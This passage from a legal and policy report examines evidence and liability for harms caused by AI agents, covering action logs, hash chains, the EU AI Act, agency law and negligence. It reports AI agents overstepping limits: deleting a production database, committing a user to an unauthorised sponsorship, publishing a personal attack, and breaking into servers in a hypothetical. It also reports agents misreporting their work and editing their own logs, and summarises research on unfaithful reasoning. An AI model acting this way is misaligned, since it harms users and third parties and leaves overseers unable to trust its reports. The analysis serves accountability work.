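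Any program can copy or invent a shared identifier, and the company that receives one can discard it. Companies that record only a sample of their traces to save storage may have no record to match. An agent that writes its own command and sends it straight to a host's API, as in the PocketOS deletion, will usually leave no shared identifier unless other software adds one. The investigator must then compare times, accounts and contents, which is easy for a single deleted database but hard for a shop that handles thousands of similar orders an hour.

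Sometimes one company's log records an event but not its cause. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines, and let twenty researchers try to make them fail over two weeks. One agent, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off mid-sentence with the message "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened with a question about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute the cut-offs to the provider's API. Given the pattern, they are probably right, but the user's side of the record showed only the unknown error. Moonshot would hold any record of the reason.

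### Handing work to another company's agent

An agent may pass part of its task to a second agent that another company runs. Srinivasan, a law graduate writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that most current liability rules assume some person authorised a particular AI system to act, and that this kind of delegation breaks that assumption. A coordinating agent can choose other agents while it is running, so no person picked the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

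Suppose the travel agency's agent sends refund requests to a payment agent at a second company, which uses an accounts agent at a third. The first agent writes "refund the Oslo ticket but leave the Bergen one". The payment agent shortens this to "refund the ticket", and the accounts agent refunds Bergen. The agency's log shows a correct instruction, and the third company's log shows that its agent followed the instruction it received. Only the second company could have recorded both versions of the message, and if it kept neither, the other two logs don't show how the instruction changed.

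A trace that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions can record the first handoff. When the agent runs as a remote service, though, the caller's span covers only the request and the wait for an answer. The steps inside the remote agent appear in the trace only if the company that runs it records and shares them.

The caller also has to trust that the remote agent's name is true, because the agent identifier in the log is text that the application or the agent service supplies, and nothing in the field proves that it is accurate. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists several systems, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, that instead let software prove its identity cryptographically. NIST, the US standards agency, has made agent identity a research priority, according to Srinivasan.

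An identifier in an action log has to distinguish the software version, the particular copy that was running, and the company that ran it. An account name does not distinguish copies. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Flux read its own earlier chat messages and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, even though they carried its own user number. It began to post its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy.

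### Making later changes visible

A company that holds a log may be tempted to alter it after an accident to avoid blame. In the ticket example, suppose the system provider holds the log and the model actually sent the wrong booking number, 4182. The system provider could change that entry to 4128, making it look as if the agent had sent the right number and the tool had cancelled the wrong booking.

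A hash chain makes this kind of change detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and the chain calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous code. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the booking number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous code.

| Entry | Booking number | Original code | Code if entry 1 becomes 4128 |
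|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model asks for a cancellation | 4182 | 182 | 128 |
| 2. The agency's software sends the command | 4182 | 456 | 078 |
| 3. The airline confirms | 4182 | 374 | 728 |

For the second entry, 7 × 182 + 4182 = 5456, which leaves 456. Changing the first entry changes every later code, so a forger who edits only that entry leaves codes that no longer match the entries. This toy function is easy to fool, since booking 5182 would also give 182. A real one, such as SHA-256, covers every character of the entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

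The system provider can change the log and recalculate the whole hash chain. The forged log is then internally consistent, but its final value is 728 instead of 374. Only someone who kept the original 374 can detect the forgery, so a hash chain that never leaves the provider's own servers gives outsiders little protection.

A digital signature on each code stops outsiders from forging the log, but the company can still sign an altered version. Outside timestamping protects better against this. The company sends its latest code to an independent service, which signs it together with the time and returns it. The service sees only the code, so it learns nothing about the bookings. Once the code is signed, the company cannot change an earlier entry without contradicting the timestamp. It can still change entries made since the last timestamp, so a company that timestamps once a day has up to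 a day to rewrite the record of an accident.

Receipts give both parties to a call a signed record of it. The agency signs its command, the airline signs a receipt with the codes of the command and the result, and each keeps a copy of the command and the receipt. If the agency later produces a log in which it sent 4128, the airline can show the agency's signed command for 4182. When two unsigned logs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

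All these methods protect what the software wrote, whether or not it was true. If a faulty logging program writes 4128 at 14:03 when the model's request contained 4182, the company will chain, sign and timestamp the error, and every later check will succeed. A chain also doesn't reveal an event that the software never logged. A receipt may reveal it if the other company recorded the event and kept its half. But many of the events that matter most for liability involve no other party that could give a receipt. When a person clicks "approve", only the software that displayed the request can record what it displayed.

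### What agents report about their own work

Agents also describe their actions in chat messages and in notes they keep for themselves. These descriptions, like the PocketOS agent's confession, are weak evidence, even though they are easy to read and often contain reasons. Shapira and colleagues found several that did not match the state of the system.

In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Someone who read only Ash's report would have believed that the confidential data no longer existed.

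Other reports were incomplete. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point, then announced "Setup Complete!" Another agent, Jarvis, listed six emails when asked for everything from the past twelve hours, then eighteen when the researcher asked it to check again. The study shows that an agent can give a confident account of an action that a simple check of the mailbox disproves. Because the study searched for failures in early software, it does not measure how often agents misreport.

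The agents' own notes were no safer, because the agents could edit every file in their workspace, including daily logs that were supposed to be append-only. After a researcher complained about being named in one of Ash's public posts, Ash removed all the researchers' names from its memory file and daily logs. A version-control program recorded the deletions, and Ash offered that record as proof. An agent with full control of the machine could have altered that record too, so a log used as evidence should come from software that the agent cannot change.

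Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This provides a record from the time of the decision, but it may not reflect the process that produced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into test questions and picking out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and the figures may not carry over to current ones. Still, a court should not treat the absence of a motive from the written reasoning as proof that no such motive influenced the model. The text is better evidence of what information the model had. If an agent wrote "4182 is the customer's booking" before it made the call, it had that number, whatever led it to choose it.

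### Srinivasan's case for compulsory logging

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff between agents, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity traceable to a developer, because a plaintiff could not tell whom to sue from even a perfect log of anonymous agents. Legislators would then decide how to divide liability when no person chose the combination of agents. They could make the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

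In the refund example, these entries would show at once that the instruction lost its meaning at the second company. They would take some storage, but much less than a full log. A model receives the whole conversation again with every call, so a log that copies each input grows far faster than the conversation. If 100 calls each add 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the log holds about 5 million tokens for 100,000 tokens of new text. A handoff entry needs only the message that passed between the agents. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte of text. Attachments can take up much more space. About ten emails with files of 10 megabytes each were enough to overwhelm another agent's mail server.

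The privacy objection is harder to answer. In the same study, Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email but then forwarded the whole email, number included. Under Srinivasan's rule, both sides of such a handoff would log another copy, and each copy could be stolen. Companies could reduce this risk by storing the messages separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. They could then delete a message when the law required it without breaking the chain. If a message is short, such as a booking number, an outsider who sees its hash could recover it by trying every possible number. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this. After a message is deleted, though, its hash is useful only for verifying a copy that someone else has kept.

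IMDA's working group listed trade secrecy, cost and time among the reasons it may not be feasible to establish the full facts of an incident. Srinivasan's proposal mostly avoids the secrecy problem, because both companies already know what passed between their agents and neither has to reveal its standing rules or its model's reasoning. Without that information, the entries would show where an instruction went wrong but rarely why.

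The choice to identify the developer is a weaker point. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install. Their owners wrote their instructions, which the agents could rewrite while running, and Moonshot or Anthropic supplied the models. An entry that named only the makers of OpenClaw would lead a victim to people who had never heard of the agent. The entry should also name whoever was running the agent, which is harder to verify when that is a private person using a rented server.

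### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, which is not yet in effect, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. This limited class includes stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but the travel agency's booking agent and the coding agent at PocketOS ordinarily would not.

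For most of these systems, the Act requires traceability suited to the system's purpose and lets the provider choose which fields to log. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, remote biometric identification is subject to stricter rules. Its logs must show the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require hash chains or signatures for any system.

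Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6).

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. By October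 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Even after those dates, a victim who discovers the harm in the seventh month may find that the companies have lawfully deleted the log. The logging duty may also end when one agent hands a task to another. If a recruitment agent passes a background check to another company's general-purpose agent, the recruitment agent's provider must keep only the logs it controls, and the other company may have no logging duty under the Act because its agent is not a high-risk system.

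## Legal theories based on authority

Agency law determines when one person or company (the principal) is legally responsible for what another (the agent) does on its behalf. Long before software agents, courts applied it to representatives who had the means to do something but not the permission. Several writers want to extend these rules to AI agents because the rules already depend on the kind of evidence that permission records and action logs supply.

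### How a principal answers for a human agent

Suppose the travel agency employs a clerk to handle bookings. The clerk has actual authority to do whatever the clerk reasonably believes the agency wants, based on what the agency has said and done. If the agency tells the clerk to rebook passengers after a cancelled flight, the clerk has authority to buy replacement seats at ordinary prices, even if nobody mentioned payment.

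Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose the agency privately forbids the clerk to spend more than $1,000 but introduces the clerk to a hotel as its purchasing manager, and the clerk orders rooms for $3,000. The agency must pay because its own conduct gave the hotel good reason to believe that the clerk could place the order; the clerk's word alone would not have been enough.

The agency can ratify the order after it is placed, either by accepting it or by keeping the rooms. The order then binds the agency as though it had agreed beforehand. The agency has to know the important facts when it ratifies, and it cannot keep the cheap rooms and reject the expensive ones.

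These three doctrines mostly determine whether a contract binds the principal, while different rules apply to torts. An employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable without any fault of its own, for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. If a clerk delivering tickets stops for coffee and knocks over a cyclist, courts call this a detour, and the agency is still liable. It would not be liable if the accident happened after the clerk had taken the van to another city to see a friend, which courts call a frolic. A client is ordinarily not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work, but may be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly.

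Railway could argue apparent authority in the PocketOS case, since the deletion command carried a valid token from PocketOS's account. But PocketOS did little to suggest to Railway that whoever held the token was authorized to order a deletion, which weakens the argument. Railway's system gave the token the power to delete volumes, and the screen on which Crane created it did not make that power obvious.

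### Why software cannot take the clerk's place

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, both sides must consent to an agency relationship. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that a language model cannot give real consent, and call its agency "flawed". Under a comment in the Restatement, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them.

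The larger difficulty is that software has no legal personality and no assets. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and a program has no legal duties to breach. A human agent also remains personally liable. A third party can sue a clerk who falsely claimed authority, and the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor. The contractor rule generally excuses the client. If a court applied it literally to an AI agent, it would excuse the user and leave the victim with nobody to sue. Anyone who borrows from agency law therefore has to specify which company takes the agent's place.

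In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to arguing that companies are not responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In November 2022, its website chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the site said the fare could not be claimed after travel. According to the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have failed for a human representative too, because a company is ordinarily responsible for what its staff tell customers at work.

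The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and did not need agency law. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies, and awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees. Much of the case depended on records. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada's contractual defence failed because it never produced the terms it relied on. The decision does not show how to divide a loss among suppliers, because the airline was the only defendant and told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot.

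California has put the same principle into a statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that the committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and cites Air Canada as one that had tried. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about the AI, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text addresses this objection by letting defendants keep every other affirmative defence, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

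A court therefore cannot assign a share of the blame to the software, but each company can still blame the others. If California law applied to the PocketOS deletion, Cursor could not argue that the model acted by itself. It could argue that PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file and that Railway's API carried out the deletion without a delay. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent searching unrelated files for a token, which would reintroduce much of the autonomy argument as a claim about foreseeability. Railway may fall outside the ban on the autonomy defense, because it did not develop, modify or use the agent that sent the command.

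### Yao's three types of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses agency law by analogy, accepting that an AI system is not a co-agent in the full legal sense. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how two people act together, in which each intends the joint activity, fits their plan around the other's, adjusts as the other acts and stays committed, and both know all this. Yao argues that AI agents cannot truly do these things but imitate them well enough that users trust them and check less. Yao looks for the point where the imitation failed, such as a step that was never part of the user's plan.

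There are three types of interaction, one of which has two forms.

| Interaction | Who decides | Doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The tool's maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the AI following instructions | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
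| Collaborative planning, with the person following the AI's advice | The AI recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the interface hid uncertainty; the person if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that no person gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

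Yao illustrates bad advice with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao illustrates drift with a scenario, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, in which a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for it.

A single incident can pass through several types, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step by asking four questions of the log:

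1. Does the log contain an overall goal set by a person?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Such a step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

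The second question is the main test for classifying a step. If the chain exists but the agent had no permission for the step, the contractor analogy applies. If there is no chain, or the agent adopted a new final goal that the user never saw, the step is drift. Crossing a high-risk boundary creates a duty to ask for confirmation but does not determine how the step is classified.

Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from this. An agent should ask before high-risk acts, show how uncertain its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a tamper-evident log. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode may bear more of the loss, but that choice does not excuse the developer if, for instance, the agent publishes false accusations about a stranger.

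### The Davos sponsorship and the attack on a maintainer

Yao takes the first of the two agent cases from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

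Yao classifies the sponsorship as a means the agent chose to reach a goal Heyneman had set. A general request for access does not authorise a five-figure payment, so under the contractor analogy Heyneman is not liable unless he controlled or knowingly approved the deal. If the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, "the developer, tool provider, or deployer may bear liability". If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket power to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

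The contractor rule is an odd choice for this case because it concerns torts, and the dispute was about a contract. Lawyers and brokers are often independent contractors, yet they routinely bind their clients to deals. Whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs depends on actual and apparent authority, and therefore on what he had done to make the businessman believe that the agent could commit him. The log of their messages would be good evidence of that. Yao's analysis better answers the later question of whether Heyneman could recover what he paid from the companies that supplied the agent.

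In the second case, from February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and write blog posts. The operator gave it few other instructions and did not read the post before the agent published it.

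Yao divides this incident into stages. The agent was following instructions when the operator delegated the work. It moved towards drift when it responded to criticism of its code by attacking a person. Publication without review again raises the question of design. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system allowed the agent to publish without detailed permissions or a review step.

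The middle stage shows how uncertain the second question is. The operator told the agent to respond on GitHub and to blog, and a hostile blog post about a GitHub dispute is connected to both instructions. A court could find a chain from those instructions to the post and apply the contractor analogy, or it could find a new aim, roughly revenge, and apply frolic and strict liability. The choice matters a good deal to the developer, and even a complete log might not settle it. It is also hard to say who the developer is, because the agent apparently ran on something like OpenClaw, the free program in the *Agents of Chaos* study, and the operator may have assembled this particular agent.

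### The four questions applied to PocketOS

This report applies Yao's framework to PocketOS, which Yao does not discuss. It relies mainly on Crane's account because Cursor and Anthropic have published no log.

The log should show the agent's overall goal, which was the routine task in staging. A chain of steps probably connects that goal to the deletion: the agent found login details that did not match, decided that deleting a volume would fix the mismatch, looked for a token and sent the command. Each step served the one before it, so this is not drift, even though the reasoning was bad.

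The third question has no single answer because Yao refers to "granted permissions" without saying which layer prevails when they conflict. The token was the only permission record that allowed the deletion. The deletion was within scope if the token prevails, but was an unauthorised means if the instruction does. The second reading seems better, since PocketOS never meant to give the agent that token.

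The answer to the fourth question is plainly yes. Somebody should have made the agent ask first, because the deletion appeared irreversible and it hurt the rental firms and their customers. Nobody reported an approval.

The contractor analogy then moves liability away from PocketOS and towards whoever built what Yao calls the agent's "unconstrained capability space". All four companies helped build it. Anthropic trained the model that chose the deletion, Cursor let it read files and run commands, Railway issued an account-wide token and ran the deletion at once, and PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it. Yao's framework has no rule for dividing the loss among them. In the Davos case, too, Yao lists the developer, tool provider and deployer as alternatives, joined by "or".

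This gap comes from the borrowed doctrines. The contractor rule frees the client from liability and the frolic rule frees the employer, but neither makes anyone else liable. In human cases, the injured party can still sue the contractor or employee. Yao instead holds the AI developer liable, comparing it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools, but that liability needs its own basis in negligence or product liability. The analogy is even less useful for PocketOS's own losses, since vicarious liability concerns claims by outsiders. It would help PocketOS mainly if a rental firm sued it.

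The framework also depends on evidence that likely defendants hold. Cursor and Anthropic would have the best record of the chain from task to deletion, and each might prefer a log that shows the other at fault. Yao acknowledges this conflict of interest and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor logs. Even a log kept honestly may mislead on the second question if the "declared subgoals" come from the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's own experiments found that such reasoning is an incomplete account of what influences an answer, so the sequence of tool calls is safer evidence.

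### Who has control?

Gabison and Xian also compare AI agents with human agents but place much more responsibility on the user. They assume that the principal has enough control over the agent to be vicariously liable for it. They add that a principal can be liable for its own fault through negligent selection, by choosing an unsuitable agent without reasonable checks, or through negligent supervision. If an AI agent passes subtasks to other agents and chooses them badly, Gabison and Xian would generally treat this as a failure of supervision by the human principal.

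Yao disagrees with Gabison and Xian mainly about control. Yao considers whether the user actually chose the means. Under the Restatement, however, an employer keeps the right of control even if it seldom uses it. A deployer such as PocketOS writes rules for its agent, can require approvals and can stop it at any time, so on that test it looks more like an employer than a client. But PocketOS had little chance to intervene in a deletion that took nine seconds, and it could not inspect or retrain the model. Supervision is the more convincing ground, because it depends on what the deployer could reasonably have done beforehand, such as limiting the token.

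Gabison and Xian also give an argument for holding providers liable. If the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, providers are often the better choice, since users may be unable to detect or fix a defect. Providers answer that they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents. Gabison and Xian propose letting the parties allocate the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have settled who is liable when there is no contract. Someone outside the contract, such as the wrong traveller, would still depend on that default rule.

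### Treating the supplier as the agent

A company that supplies an AI system, unlike the system itself, has legal personality and assets and can consent. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* argue that Workday, rather than its software, is the employers' agent. US employment discrimination statutes extend to "any agent" of an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

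In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead on that basis. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes the judge's concern that companies could otherwise escape liability by saying they had handed the function to AI. The judge also explained that the seller of a spreadsheet program does not become an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort applicants by birth date.

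*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) uses the Restatement to defend the theory that a supplier such as Workday can be an employer's agent. An agent must be subject to the principal's control, and Chang argues that employers have this control even though they cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, because they can end the contract, switch features off and override results. On this reading, the law requires a right of control, not constant use of it. Calling the supplier an "independent contractor" in the contract does not determine whether it is an agent. The test is how much weight its output carries in the decision. The supplier is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, because a recommendation against a candidate then works like a rejection, but not if they treat the recommendations as one input among several.

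Chang finds "strong evidence" for the theory in the agreement of three independent drafters: the judge, California's civil rights regulator and Mobley's lawyers. The regulator's agreement gives the theory some support, because its October 2025 rules define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional function through an automated system. But Mobley's lawyers were repeating a ruling in their client's favour, so their agreement is hardly independent.

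This theory is more useful than Yao's for allocating loss among providers because it separates suppliers that make decisions from those that only supply a tool. It also excludes the publisher of an open model, because the employer has delegated nothing to that publisher. In the PocketOS case, Railway would probably count as a tool supplier and Cursor as a supplier that makes decisions. Anthropic is harder to place because its model chose the steps, but PocketOS delegated the work to Cursor's product. The theory rests partly on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, which a victim of an ordinary tort cannot use.

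Mobley's case has grown, but the court has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its tools discriminated. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin held that, under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute.

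The most recent filings are from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed broader class claims and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It also says "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored most of those who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

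Dividing records between a supplier and its customers can help the supplier with that second argument. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. According to Maatman and colleagues, some of the outside companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. In the same order, the judge kept Workday's bias tests confidential because its lawyers had chosen the test data in order to give legal advice. Applicants may therefore fail to prove that the software scored them, even when a record exists, because the company they sued does not control it.

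### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Agency law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal. If a travel agency's clerk notices that a hotel has left a zero off its price, the travel agency cannot claim ignorance. The law does not treat software as having knowledge, so when two programs make a contract, a court has to find the relevant knowledge outside the programs.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2*. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its market with very few orders. To close the positions of some customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether, Quoine's platform automatically used their bitcoin to buy ether at whatever price was on offer. The only substantial offers came from the trading program of another company, B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for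 one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. Four of the five judges asked whether B2C2's programmer wrote the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. They would also have considered anything that he or the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. They found no such knowledge or purpose, and Quoine lost.

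Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He concluded that an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would at once have recognised a fundamental error, and he would have let the reversal stand.

The majority relied on the fact that the programs were deterministic: the same input always gave the same output, so each result could be traced to a programmer's choice. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems that are not deterministic, which usually include agents that plan with a language model. Nobody at the model provider chose the specific price such an agent will offer. Engineers at the model provider, the system provider's staff who wrote the built-in instructions, and the deployer's employee who typed the task all shaped its behaviour. A court that followed the majority would have to choose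 among them, and might find that none had the relevant knowledge. The majority's reference to the person running the program suggests looking to the deployer, at least if it learned of the mistake and let the agent continue.

Mance's approach is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require a programmer. To apply the majority's test, a court would want design documents, prompts and internal messages from before the trade. Under Mance's approach, an action log showing the agreed price and the market price at the time of the trade would provide most of the evidence needed.

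## Legal theories based on care and control

A victim who sues in negligence doesn't have to show that the software was anybody's agent. The claim concerns each company's own conduct, such as how it tested a model, how much access it gave a token, or whether it let a person refuse an action. Negligence therefore suits a chain of suppliers better than the doctrines about authority do, and a victim can use it against several companies at once. But if every company took reasonable care and the agent still caused damage, the victim recovers nothing in negligence.

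### The four elements and the records that help prove them

If one of the car rental firms that lost its bookings in the PocketOS deletion sued Cursor and Railway, it would have to prove that they owed it a duty of care, that they breached that duty, that the breach caused its loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

IMDA's working group mostly discussed the law of Singapore, where a duty of care depends on whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. Contracts are the most useful evidence here because they show who dealt with whom and how they had divided the risk. The rental firm had a contract with PocketOS but apparently none with Cursor or Railway, which weakens its case for proximity to either of them. Courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss. Permission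 records help a little, since a token that gives access to a company's live data shows whose losses were foreseeable. The log of the accident adds almost nothing, because a duty depends on what the defendant could have known beforehand.

A company breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable company would. Permission records are good evidence of this because they show which safeguards somebody chose, such as an account-wide token or a confirmation setting. Contracts and product documentation show which safeguards a company promised, and the action log shows whether they worked during the accident. An approval may count against whoever gave it, depending on what the screen showed them. Records from before the accident can matter more than records of the accident itself. The support thread from mid-April, about another customer who had deleted the wrong volume, is some of the best evidence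 that Railway knew of the danger.

To prove causation, the rental firm must show that it would have avoided the harm if the defendant had been careful. The action log is the main evidence, but in the PocketOS case it points to more than one cause. The database would probably have survived if the token had been narrower, if Cursor had asked for confirmation, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Because all three omissions were causes, this test cannot be used to choose between the companies. Approval records can help a defendant. If they showed that PocketOS's staff had accepted each of the last fifty requests within a second, Cursor could argue that one more request would not have saved the database.

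A loss is too remote to recover if its type was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach. A contract that describes the agent's intended work, or a permission with a spending limit, is evidence of the losses its makers should have foreseen. The action log shows exactly how the harm happened, which usually matters less.

### IMDA's class-booking case

The working group tested these elements on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by reading the screen and clicking. Its terms allow everyday tasks, forbid illegal ones and make users responsible for whatever the agent does. A customer, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action.

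Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers, which Z had protected with industry-standard security measures. The break-in causes further downtime and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally consult Alice about, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

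Alice had allowed the agent to read this document. Her instruction gave the example of checking before opening sensitive data she had *not* previously authorised, so that example doesn't cover the break-in. Her general rule about high-impact actions does, as do Y's terms. No record permitted the break-in, but as with PocketOS's rules about git, the most specific wording did not address what happened.

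The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably hurt Z and its customers. It was less sure about proximity, because a duty to everyone a general-purpose agent might reach would be a duty to the world at large. Some members answered that companies with more control over an agent are closer to its potential victims. Z has a better argument for proximity than its customers, since Alice's link pointed to Z's servers before anything went wrong.

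The table lists what each party controlled and what care might have required of it. It follows the group's analysis but adds defence arguments where the group gave none.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required | Argument against liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation, and any tendency to cheat | It cannot anticipate every use, and no known safeguard is perfect |
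| Tool provider | The browser controller's code, access controls and rate limits | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful, and disclosing the limits of such blocks | The tool correctly carried out the actions the model chose |
| System provider (Y) | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys users and avoids illegal acts; adding safeguards if it doesn't; warning of the remaining risk | It warned Alice, and it had no relationship with Z |
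| User (Alice) | Her instructions, the data she shared, her supervision | Asking for confirmation of risky steps; some monitoring | She did ask, and an assistant that needs constant watching is of little use |
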